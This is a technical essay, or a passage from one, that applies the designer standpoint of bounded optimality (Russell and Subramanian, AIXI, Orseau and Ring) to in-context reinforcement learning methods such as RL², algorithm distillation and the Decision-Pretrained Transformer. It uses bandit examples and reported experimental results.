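# Networks that learn in context: applying the designer standpoint to the training process and to the learner it produces

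## Choosing a program instead of choosing each action

The designer standpoint is a way of judging artificial agents by asking which program would be best to install on a given machine, considering the environments the machine will face. It replaces the older question of which action an ideal reasoner would take at each moment. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s for agents with limited time and memory. It is simplest to apply to devices whose program never changes, such as a mail sorter. A neural network that learns in context is a harder case because, after training ends and its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) stop changing, it still improves at a new task as it reads the record of its own attempts and their results. The network is a program that somebody selected, but it also, in some sense, selects from many ways of behaving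 one that suits its current task.

### A machine with two arms

This subject requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. We can introduce them with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two arms.

A player has ten pulls on a two-armed slot machine. The player knows that each pull of the left arm has a 50% chance of paying one coin. The right arm is either live and pays a coin on every pull, or dead and never pays, and the player can't tell which by looking at it. The right arm is live on 40% of the machines the player might use.

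The player is the agent and the machine is the environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the two take turns. The agent sends an action (which arm), the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward (here a coin or no coin), and the next cycle begins. The history is the record of all exchanges so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history, and its value in an environment is the total reward it earns there on average. A prior is a set of probabilities over environments before the first action, here 0.4 for live and 0.6 for dead. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the actual environment. A player who knew the state of the right arm would collect ten coins if it was live and an average of five if it was dead.

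| Policy | Coins if live | Coins if dead | Average over the prior | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Right once; stay if it pays, otherwise left for good | 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

The exploring policy in the last row is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over this prior. It pulls the right arm first, even though that arm pays on the first pull with probability 0.4 and the left with 0.5, because the player can use what the pull reveals in the nine later pulls. Under a different prior, in which fewer than one machine in eleven had a live right arm, the player would do better never to pull it.

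In the usual bandit problem, the player doesn't know the reward rate of either arm. The traditional Bayesian treatment, as Hutter describes it, assumes a uniform prior over the unknown rates and maximises expected total reward. Many researchers call the resulting policy optimal, though reasonable alternatives exist and they choose the uniform prior by hand.

### An ideal agent for every computable environment

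AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, is an attempt to manage without a prior made for the problem at hand. Its candidate environments are all those that a computer program could generate, and each program q gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. In cycle k the agent then takes the action

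$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(x_k \dots x_m \mid \text{history},\, a_k \dots a_m)$$

Here ξ is the probability, under those weights, that the environment returns the inputs x in response to the actions, given the history so far. The bracketed term is the total reward up to the last cycle, m. Each sum averages over what the environment may return, and each max picks the best action at that point. Because there is a max at every cycle, the theory specifies the best next action after each possible history, until the end of the agent's life. Hutter suggests that we can regard AIXI as optimal by construction, in the same sense as the Bayesian solution to a bandit problem, but with a preference for short programs instead of a uniform prior.

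Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later turned the agent into a yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of computable environments whose total reward stays within a bound, V is the value of π in environment μ, and K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. In words: add up how well the agent does everywhere, and let simple environments count for more. Some such weighting is unavoidable, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, because the environments are infinite in number and unbounded in complexity, and no uniform average over them exists. AIXI gets the top score.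 *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the condition for this, which is easy to miss: the agent and the measure have to use the same reference computer, since the length of a program depends on the language in which somebody writes it.

An agent with the best average score can still fail completely in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to reward 1 forever and action 1 leads to reward 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Whichever action any agent takes first, it would get no reward in one of the two environments. This includes AIXI, which is best only on average across environments, using the weights it assigns to them.

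The larger omission is the amount of computation required. AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter shows that a cut-down version is superior to any other agent limited to time t and program length l, but it needs on the order of t·2^l steps, and for programs of a thousand bits the second factor alone exceeds 10^300. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that predicting the effects of actions can take extensive computation even when the environment has a short description. The universal intelligence measure has the same problem, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition that can't be applied directly to real agents.

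### The designer's problem

Five years before AIXI, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had put the limits of the machine into the definition itself. They start from an architecture M, a fixed interpreter that runs a program for one time step, updates the program's internal state and emits an action, which may be no action at all if the program is still at work. The set L_M contains every program that M can run. A utility function U gives a number to each complete history of the environment's states, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when program l runs on M in environment E. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will meet puts a probability p(E) on each. The problem is then to find

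$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal.

This sum has nearly the same form as the universal measure, with p(E) in place of the complexity weights. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the universal measure still makes sense over a smaller set of environments. The difference lies in which functions are maximised over. The classical ideal, which Russell and Subramanian call perfect rationality, maximises over every function from sequences of percepts to actions, whether or not any program can deliver those actions in time. Bounded optimality maximises only over the functions that some program on M can produce by the time each action is due, which can exclude even computable functions.

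In chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the perfect move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and its clock would run out. So no program plays the perfectly rational game on a personal computer. However, a computer with eight megabytes of memory has a finite number of possible programs, 2^(2^26), so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, even if nobody can say which.

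In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility for each decision while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian reply that finding the best deliberation also takes time, often more than the original decision, and that a quick, imperfect search is hard to justify for one decision alone. It can be justified over the unbounded range of decisions that the same program will have to make. Actions and deliberations are products of programs, they write, and "it is over programs that designers have control". Game theorists had already considered a similar shift from choosing actions to choosing programs. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. When players without computational limits meet for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is betrayal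 throughout, but Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists between simple automata if their number of states is small enough relative to the number of rounds.

The bandit is a simpler example of the same point. When nothing restricts the set of policies, choosing a whole policy at the outset is equivalent to choosing the best action at every step, as Hutter proves for AIXI. The equivalence fails when the machine is limited. Suppose the player's program runs on hardware with no memory, so it must make the same choice, or the same random mixture of choices, at every pull. It can no longer follow the exploring policy. The best remaining program always pulls the left arm and earns 5.0 coins. Pulling the right arm first, which was correct for an unlimited player, is now a waste because later pulls can't depend on what it reveals. With one bit of memory, the player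 can earn 6.7 coins again. On a limited machine, then, the value of an action depends on the program it belongs to.

Time limits have the same effect. Russell and Subramanian consider a device with three decision rules, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds, and a deadline that falls at a random moment within ten seconds. The highest-quality rule has an expected value of 0.21, because it meets the deadline only 30 per cent of the time. The five-second rule has an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that could use forty neural networks with different running times, assuming a particular relationship between running time and accuracy. At the arrival rate that suited both designs best, about six letters a minute, an optimal sequence of networks outperformed the best single network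 by about 7 per cent with no additional computing power. This modest gain in a stylised model came entirely from the choice of program.

The utility function U is part of neither the agent nor its environment. It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and the program may or may not represent it. The exploring player, for example, has a good program that only tells it to pull right, and to switch to the left permanently if nothing comes out. The program doesn't use the prior of 0.4 or calculate an average. Because U is outside the program, a designer can judge the program by its results, and a program that explicitly calculates expected utilities is not rated higher for doing so. In *Universal Intelligence*, by contrast, the environment sends the goal to the agent as a reward signal.

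All this assumes that the designer knows M, U and p(E). If p(E) is wrong, the program is optimal for a world the agent does not inhabit, like a player who explores when almost none of the machines' arms are live. The definition also leaves out the computation needed to find the best program, and an exact search is infeasible for any sizeable machine. Russell and Subramanian constructed optimal programs only for short sequences of ready-made rules. For richer cases they proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster or larger by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. Finally, the definition assumes that nothing that happens in E can rewrite the program or switch M off.

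### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take that protection away. Both AIXI and the bounded-optimal agent do their computing somewhere apart from the world, they observe, and are for that reason immortal. In their own model, which they reach by way of an agent that rewrites its own program, the environment holds the agent's code in its memory and also runs it. One can picture a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a tape for the agent that the machine reads and overwrites like any other working tape. The best agent is

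$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The initial program π₁ is a string of at most l bits, and π_t is whatever occupies the agent's place at time t. The probability that the environment turns one into the next is ρ, or in practice someone's best estimate of it. The utility is u, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one maximises only once, at the front, and the rest averages over what the environment does. A time limit is no longer necessary, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets, but a length limit is necessary because the optimal program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. The limit applies only to the initial program, so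 later contents may be longer.

They illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The designer fills in a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. If moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time. To protect the heart, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them. This learning would result from the designer's choice of initial cells.

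Orseau and Ring conclude that "genuine choice" belongs only to the processes that set the initial program before interaction begins, such as the programmers, because the environment computes every later step. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so this privilege is relative.

The definition is so general that it offers very little to calculate with. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow applications it may be a step back from Russell's, since it no longer shows the loop of action and observation, and that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, are blunter, doubting that the model is useful as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. That complaint is fair if we want to know what an optimal initial program looks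 like, but it doesn't affect the observation about where in the formula the choice occurs.

Some recent work on idealised agents instead tries to have the agent model itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their inputs. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about environments that do not contain it, whereas these agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. An agent's actions are therefore evidence about similarly built agents. Two identical copies in a prisoners' dilemma can then both cooperate, because each copy's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

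Such predictions can converge on the truth only if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI fails this condition in a world that contains other AIXI agents, since they are harder to compute than anything in its class of environments. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of hypotheses that meet it. Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct variant, which applies AIXI's kind of prior to the joint sequence of actions and inputs. They proved that for some sequences of actions its predictions go wrong even when each input merely repeats the agent's last action. But an adversary picks those sequences in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent's own policy would ever produce them. These results fix the problem with the boundary between agent and world, but they do not bring back the limited machine M. Wyeth and Hutter name unbounded computation as the serious weakness of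 an earlier agent in this family that they otherwise admire.

### When the chosen program learns

Russell and Subramanian placed learning outside the agent. A learning algorithm observes training episodes, finds a good rule for each running time and estimates the rule's quality. A second procedure then arranges the rules into a program whose value is, with high probability, provably close to that of the best one. The agent that runs this program learns nothing further. They listed agents with an internal learning component among the most interesting open questions, and they expected that a program too small to hold one lasting best configuration would have to rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

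A network that learns in context contains its own learning component, and so does the exploring player, on a small scale. After the first pull, the player behaves like the "always right" program on some machines and like the "always left" program on others, though the designer installed neither outright. On Orseau and Ring's account, the designer also made the choice between these behaviours by fixing the initial bits, and what follows is only computation. But one can equally treat the position after the first pull as a new design problem, with nine pulls left, one bit of memory and new odds, and ask how well the installed program selects a policy for it. This leaves open whether the analysis stops at the first choice or applies again when the chosen program itself learns and selects behaviour.

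## How training produces a network that learns in context

Russell and Subramanian's designer compares every program the machine can run and installs the best one. Nobody can do this for a neural network, where every possible setting of the thousands or billions of weights is a program. Engineers start with random weights, and a training algorithm changes them in small steps in whatever direction improves a score on practice tasks. The engineers and this training process form the outer tier of the design. The inner learner is the trained network, which adapts to a task while its weights stay fixed. The engineers also set the task distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each practice task during training and serves as p(E) in the designer's equation.

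The score used in training strongly affects what the network becomes. Researchers have mainly scored the network on how much reward it earns, how closely it matches a recorded learner, or how well it predicts the best action.

### Training on reward

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) both trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one time step at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next.

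In Duan and colleagues' version, the training process draws a task from the distribution and the network plays several episodes of it in a row. They call this series a trial. At each step the network receives the new state of the environment, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins. The weights don't change during a trial. After a large batch of trials, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts them to increase

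$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,M}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights, ρ for the task distribution, M for a task drawn from it, and γ for a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum covers the whole trial. This is the designer's equation again, with weights in place of programs.

The training objective has no explicit term for exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit in summing rewards over all the episodes, because what the network finds out in the first episode increases its rewards in later ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with an eleven-armed bandit that lasted five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount encoding which arm gave 5. On the first pull, the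 eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, while choosing any other arm gave 1.4 on average. The trained network still pulled the eleventh arm first, then used the remaining four pulls on the arm that gave 5.

In this method, the training algorithm uses the reward as its signal, and the network also receives the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input in their two-armed bandit tasks, the network performed at chance. They also found that the procedure a network learns can differ from the one that trained it. Their training algorithm was model-free, meaning it reinforces rewarded actions without representing what those actions lead to. They applied it to a task from neuroscience in which each first move usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. When a reward followed a rare transition, the trained network tended to switch to the other first move,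 as a planner who knew the transition probabilities would. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations of this pattern are possible.

Duan and colleagues compared their network with hand-designed bandit algorithms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows average total reward for three of their nine settings. Thompson sampling draws a reward rate for each arm from a probability distribution based on the rewards so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. The Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal choice for an endless bandit with discounted rewards.

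| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did clearly worse than the Gittins method in the largest setting. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate that method's recorded choices, and it then performed equally well. So weights that good existed, but training on reward had failed to find them.

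Duan and colleagues describe their approach as learning the algorithm "instead of acting as the designers ourselves". They did not write the rule by which the network explores and updates, but they still chose the task distribution, the number of episodes in a trial, the architecture and the outer training algorithm.

### Imitating a learning algorithm

A practical drawback of training on reward is that the network has to interact with the practice tasks throughout and find good ways of learning by trial and error. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from the records of an algorithm that already learns, called the source algorithm.

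First, they draw a task at random and run the source algorithm on it from scratch until it has solved the task, saving every observation, action and reward in order. They repeat this for thousands of tasks. Next, they train a transformer, a network that can attend to any part of a long sequence, to predict each recorded action from what came before it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\big)$$

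where n counts the recorded histories, h is the history up to the previous step, and o is the current observation. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to what the source algorithm actually did. Finally, they freeze the weights and put the network in a new task with an empty context, which fills up with its own observations, actions and rewards.

The network improves at the new task because the source algorithm improved in the training records. The recorded behaviour usually gets slightly better every few episodes, so a network that predicts it accurately has to produce behaviour slightly better than what it sees in its context. This only works if the context is long enough to contain the improvement. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length, the first signs of learning appeared at around one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four.

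Their test environments hide the goal, so that the network can locate it only through reward:

- Dark Room is a 9×9 grid. The agent knows its own position, has 20 steps per episode, and gets a reward of 1 at each step it spends on an invisible goal square. A harder version has a 17×17 grid and pays only once.
- In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth 1. Each can be on any of 81 squares, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training.
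- Watermaze is a three-dimensional pool that the agent sees as camera images. The hidden platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is infinite.

Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 learning histories for the two Dark environments and 4,000 for Watermaze. They trained five networks per environment and tested each on 20 tasks, for 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze. The distilled networks learned in context in all three environments. In the Dark environments they matched the final performance of an RL² network trained on a billion steps of live interaction, and in Watermaze they came within 13 per cent of it.

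The most informative comparison is with a baseline that Laskin and colleagues call expert distillation. It uses the same architecture and equally long contexts, but trains only on data from agents that have already mastered their tasks. In most environments its performance stayed flat or declined. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records don't show a network how to search for one in an unfamiliar room. The baseline improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where agents start on random squares and sometimes land near the key. In a further test, the researchers filled the context with the behaviour of a half-trained agent. The baseline roughly maintained that agent's level, while the network trained on records of learning continued to improve until it was close to optimal. The training records therefore have to show agents learning, because a long context is not enough by itself.

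The distilled networks also needed much less experience than the source algorithm to reach a good policy, because of how Laskin and colleagues prepared the data. In the Dark environments, the source algorithm ran a hundred agents in parallel and learned from their pooled experience, but the researchers saved each agent's history separately. Each history therefore shows the improvement produced by a hundred agents' experience but contains only one agent's share of that experience. For a source with a single agent, they got a similar speed-up by keeping only every tenth episode, so that 2,000 episodes of learning became 200. The source algorithm still reached slightly better final performance, using a separate set of weights for each task.

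It is less obvious what a perfectly distilled network would be. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_t)\,P_\phi(a_t\mid x_t,M)$$

Here x is the context, M a task and φ the source algorithm. They interpret the formula as guessing the task from the context and then acting as the source algorithm would in that task. The guess matters only when the context omits something that influenced the source algorithm, such as earlier episodes, as it nearly always does in practice. They define the source algorithm as picking its actions from the history alone, so given the complete history, the last factor is the same for every task and the formula reduces to the source algorithm itself.

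### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also train a transformer by prediction, but they don't need records of learning. For each practice task they take a dataset D of interactions, which may come from random play, pick a state s at random, and attach as a label the best action a* in that state. The network sees growing portions of the dataset, D₁, D₂ and so on, and its weights minimise

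$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}-\log M_\theta\big(a^{\star}\mid s,\,D_j\big)$$

The result is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Given an existing dataset from a new task, it can take the action to which it assigns the highest probability. If it has to gather its own data, it samples actions according to their predicted probabilities and adds each completed episode to its context.

The network explores because it samples its actions, as the slot machine from the previous section shows. On 40 per cent of machines the right arm is live and the correct label is "right"; on the others the correct label is "left". A perfectly trained network with an empty context would therefore predict "right" with probability 0.4. If it always took the more probable action, it would pull left every time and earn 5.0 coins over ten pulls. If it samples, it pulls right with probability 0.4 on each turn until it has seen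 what the right arm does, and then it knows which arm to use. It then earns about 6.4 coins on average over the ten pulls, compared with 6.7 for the Bayes-optimal player.

This way of acting is called posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that their trained network is equivalent to it under certain conditions. Posterior sampling is a good strategy with known limits on its regret, but the example shows it can do worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. Training on reward targets the Bayes-optimal policy directly, but searching for that policy is harder.

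Lee and colleagues first tested the method on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards and average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the network had to choose an arm from existing data, it did better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest observed average, and about as well as Thompson sampling. When it gathered its own data, it explored about as well as algorithms designed for exploration. In another experiment, the arms' payoffs followed a hidden linear pattern, which the algorithm that collected the training data ignored. The network still learned to exploit the pattern as efficiently as a specialised algorithm, which it could not have done by exactly copying the data-collecting algorithm.

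*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) fits this method into a general framework, in which a context algorithm collects the histories and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate. In algorithm distillation the two are the same. Lee and colleagues separate them, which requires an expert that knows the best action. Such an expert is trivial to provide for a bandit with known payoffs. For other practice tasks, they suggest running a slow but reliable learning algorithm on each task until it finds the best action.

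### An imperfect designer

Training is not guaranteed to find the best program. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a reward-trained network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if it is expressive enough and the optimiser finds the global optimum, the best possible setting of the weights. But training algorithms search locally, taking small steps from their starting point. Duan and colleagues saw the effects of this outside bandits too. On random tasks with ten states and five actions, their network earned a reward of 156 over ten episodes, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm, but over a hundred episodes it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed algorithm. They attribute the reversal to the outer problem getting harder as trials get longer. In a maze experiment, performance varied greatly with the random initial weights. Even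 the best network, which usually took a shorter route to the target in its second episode, sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

The network also trains on a finite sample of tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks and tested them on tasks they had not seen. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks did so to some extent, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424, roughly 18 and 37 per cent of all possible tasks. That is a lot of training for a grid of 81 squares, particularly since each training task requires a full run of the source algorithm.

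Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, reduced this demand by building part of the skill into the architecture. They added a layer that looks for earlier places in the context where the same short sequence occurred, so the designers specified a step that transformers otherwise have to learn during training. On Key-to-Door, their network came close to optimal with 100 training goals, and they reported needing up to 27 times less data. It was also easier to train. In one Dark Room comparison, a random search over training settings found a good network after just over 20 attempts, while standard algorithm distillation needed more than 400. Neither method could generalise from ten goals.

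Training can also produce the ability to learn in context and later destroy it. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence consisted of eight labeled images followed by a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find the answer in its context. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store all the labels in its weights. To see which it did, the researchers tested it on sequences in which they had assigned new labels at random, so that only the context could help.

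Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier work had stopped at 500,000 training steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. Deeper networks were no more resistant to the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and so did a moderately uneven distribution, with a few characters common and most rare. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline and may have eliminated it. Singh and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that circuits for the two methods compete within the network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes both the rise and the fall to a mixture of competition and cooperation between strategies.

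This is a problem for the outer tier, because an engineer who keeps the network with the lowest training loss may install one that has stopped learning from its context. On the training distribution, such a network gets the same answers as one that still learns. Zisman and colleagues cite the disappearance of in-context learning as one reason why in-context reinforcement learning is unstable and expensive to train. However, Singh and colleagues' evidence comes from labelling images, where memorising can completely replace learning from context. Memorising can't do this in Dark Room, because nothing the agent observes at the start reveals the goal. A network could at most memorise the training goals and search only those squares, which would look like learning until the goal was on a different square.

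### Longer histories at lower cost

A transformer's computation grows with the square of the length of its context. Algorithm distillation needs contexts that span several episodes, so Laskin and colleagues used only environments with short episodes and named this as the method's main limitation. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out, and whatever the network learned from them is lost unless later steps also reflect it.

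Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with a state-space model. In its basic form, such a model updates a hidden state h for each new input x by the rule h_k = A·h_{k−1} + B·x_k and computes its output from h, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. They could therefore train on entire learning histories, keeping one episode in every four to ten, with a consumer graphics card. They used four simulated robot tasks with continuous movements and episodes of 50 to 200 steps. The state-space model outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four, though only slightly on two. On a task in which a running robot has to discover the desired speed, only the version with the full history learned effectively. On the simplest task, reaching for a hidden target, a shorter context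 worked better. The tests were small, with three trained networks and ten new tasks per environment.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao kept the transformer but gave it a second memory. The most recent steps remain in the context in full. When the context fills up, another transformer compresses it and the previous summary into a new summary with a fixed number of vectors, and a learned gate determines how much of the old summary to keep. They tested this with a bandit in which an interruption of meaningless, unrewarded steps separates the first 50 pulls from the last 50. Standard algorithm distillation with an equally short context lost everything from before the interruption and had to explore again. A version with a long context handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length in its training data, but did much worse at 100 and 200. The model with compressed memory matched the source algorithm at both lengths.

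The new method used 81 per cent less computation per action than standard algorithm distillation in Dark Room and 93 per cent less on a set of robot-arm tasks. The reduction was 58 per cent in Key-to-Door, where rewards are rare and it is harder to tell which steps are worth remembering. There the method scored higher than standard distillation but lower than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which had the advantage of optimal-action labels. Ma and colleagues point out that a poor source algorithm limited both forms of distillation, and that more memory cannot correct this. Their method also reintroduces a problem of recurrent networks. Training has to trace each error back through a chain of memory updates, which becomes unstable over long histories, so they cut the chain off after a limited number of compressions.

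## In what sense the trained network is itself a designer

A network that learns in context behaves differently after a lucky first episode than after an unlucky one, even though its weights have not changed. We could say that it has designed a policy for its current task. That might describe a real process inside the network, or it might be a loose way of talking about one very long policy that training produced in advance. To find out which, we have to state both tiers exactly.

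### A map from histories to policies

Most of the notation comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). An environment is a function e that takes a history and the next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent is a function λ that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action, so Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They present reinforcement learning as the problem of an "agent designer" who wants the best-performing agent from some available set.

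For a network, the available agents are those it can compute with different weights. If λ_w is the agent that results from weights w, the outer tier's version of the designer's problem is to find

$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{w}\sum_{M}\rho(M)\,V(\lambda_w,M)$$

where ρ is the task distribution and V is the expected total reward, or the imitation or prediction score if engineers train on that instead.

Now suppose that training is over and a history h has occurred. As Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the agent now faces what is in effect a new environment, e_h(h′, a) = e(h·h′, a), where h·h′ means h followed by h′. We can cut the agent at the same place:

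$$\lambda_w^{h}(h')=\lambda_w(h\cdot h')$$

The network's continuation policy after a history h is the rule for everything it will do from then on. Different histories can lead to different continuation policies, so a network with fixed weights is a map from histories to policies, and this map is the inner tier.

The exploring player at the slot machine is about the smallest example. Its program is to pull the right arm until a pull pays nothing, and then always pull left. As long as every pull has paid, its continuation policy is the program it started with, which on a live machine means pulling right forever. After one failure, the continuation policy is "always left". These are its only two continuation policies, so one bit of memory is enough to record which applies. In general, a network with b bits of memory has at most 2^b continuation policies, however many histories it meets.

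Bowling and Elelimy also divide the agent into a learner and what it learns. A fixed rule reduces the history h to a state, a policy π assigns actions to states, and a learning rule σ assigns to each history one policy from a set Π, or probabilities over that set. In the Dark Room grid, the state could be the current square, a policy would give a direction for every square, and σ would be whatever in the network turns the record of earlier episodes into such a policy. The policy σ(h) leaves out any learning after h, which the continuation policy includes. *Position* (2026) uses the same learning rule and contrasts continual learning with the usual practice, in which an agent searches for a policy, stops learning, and is then deployed with that policy. An in-context learner fits neither description neatly, because its weights stop changing but σ continues to operate.

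The inner tier designs, in the sense at issue here, if some criterion C predicts the map:

$$\lambda_w^{h}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\;C(\pi,h)$$

C might be the reward that each policy would earn on average over the remaining steps, given the information h contains about the task. The formula needs a restriction, because every map satisfies it for some C, such as one that gives a score of 1 to whatever the network does after h and 0 to everything else. The claim only has content if C is much shorter than a list of the network's responses and also predicts its responses to histories that nobody has tried.

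### One long policy

On the deflationary reading, there is only one designer. The function λ_w assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history, so fixing w also fixes how the network responds to each history. The outer equation contains a single maximisation, and once that has selected w, there is nothing left to choose. Orseau and Ring took this view when they said that only the processes that set the initial program make genuine choices.

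A theorem by Abel and colleagues strengthens the objection. They prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of other agents such that the first agent behaves exactly as if it were switching among them. Consider a player who always pulls the left arm and learns nothing. It behaves as if it switched after every pull between two players who alternate arms, one starting with the left and the other with the right. In an endless game it would never settle on either, so relative to this pair it would count as an agent that never stops searching. Abel and colleagues use "as if" deliberately and stress that the same behaviour allows many interpretations. Finding some set of policies among which the network appears to select is therefore not enough to establish a second designer.

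The deflationary reading is mathematically correct, but if we apply it consistently, it also removes the outer designer, who is part of the environment too. It also explains little about what training fixed. Duan and colleagues' largest bandit setting had 50 arms and 500 pulls. Each pull has 100 possible combinations of arm and outcome, so there are 10^1000 possible complete histories. Training could not have selected a response to each one. It selected weights using a tiny sample of histories, and those weights produce the other responses by some general procedure.

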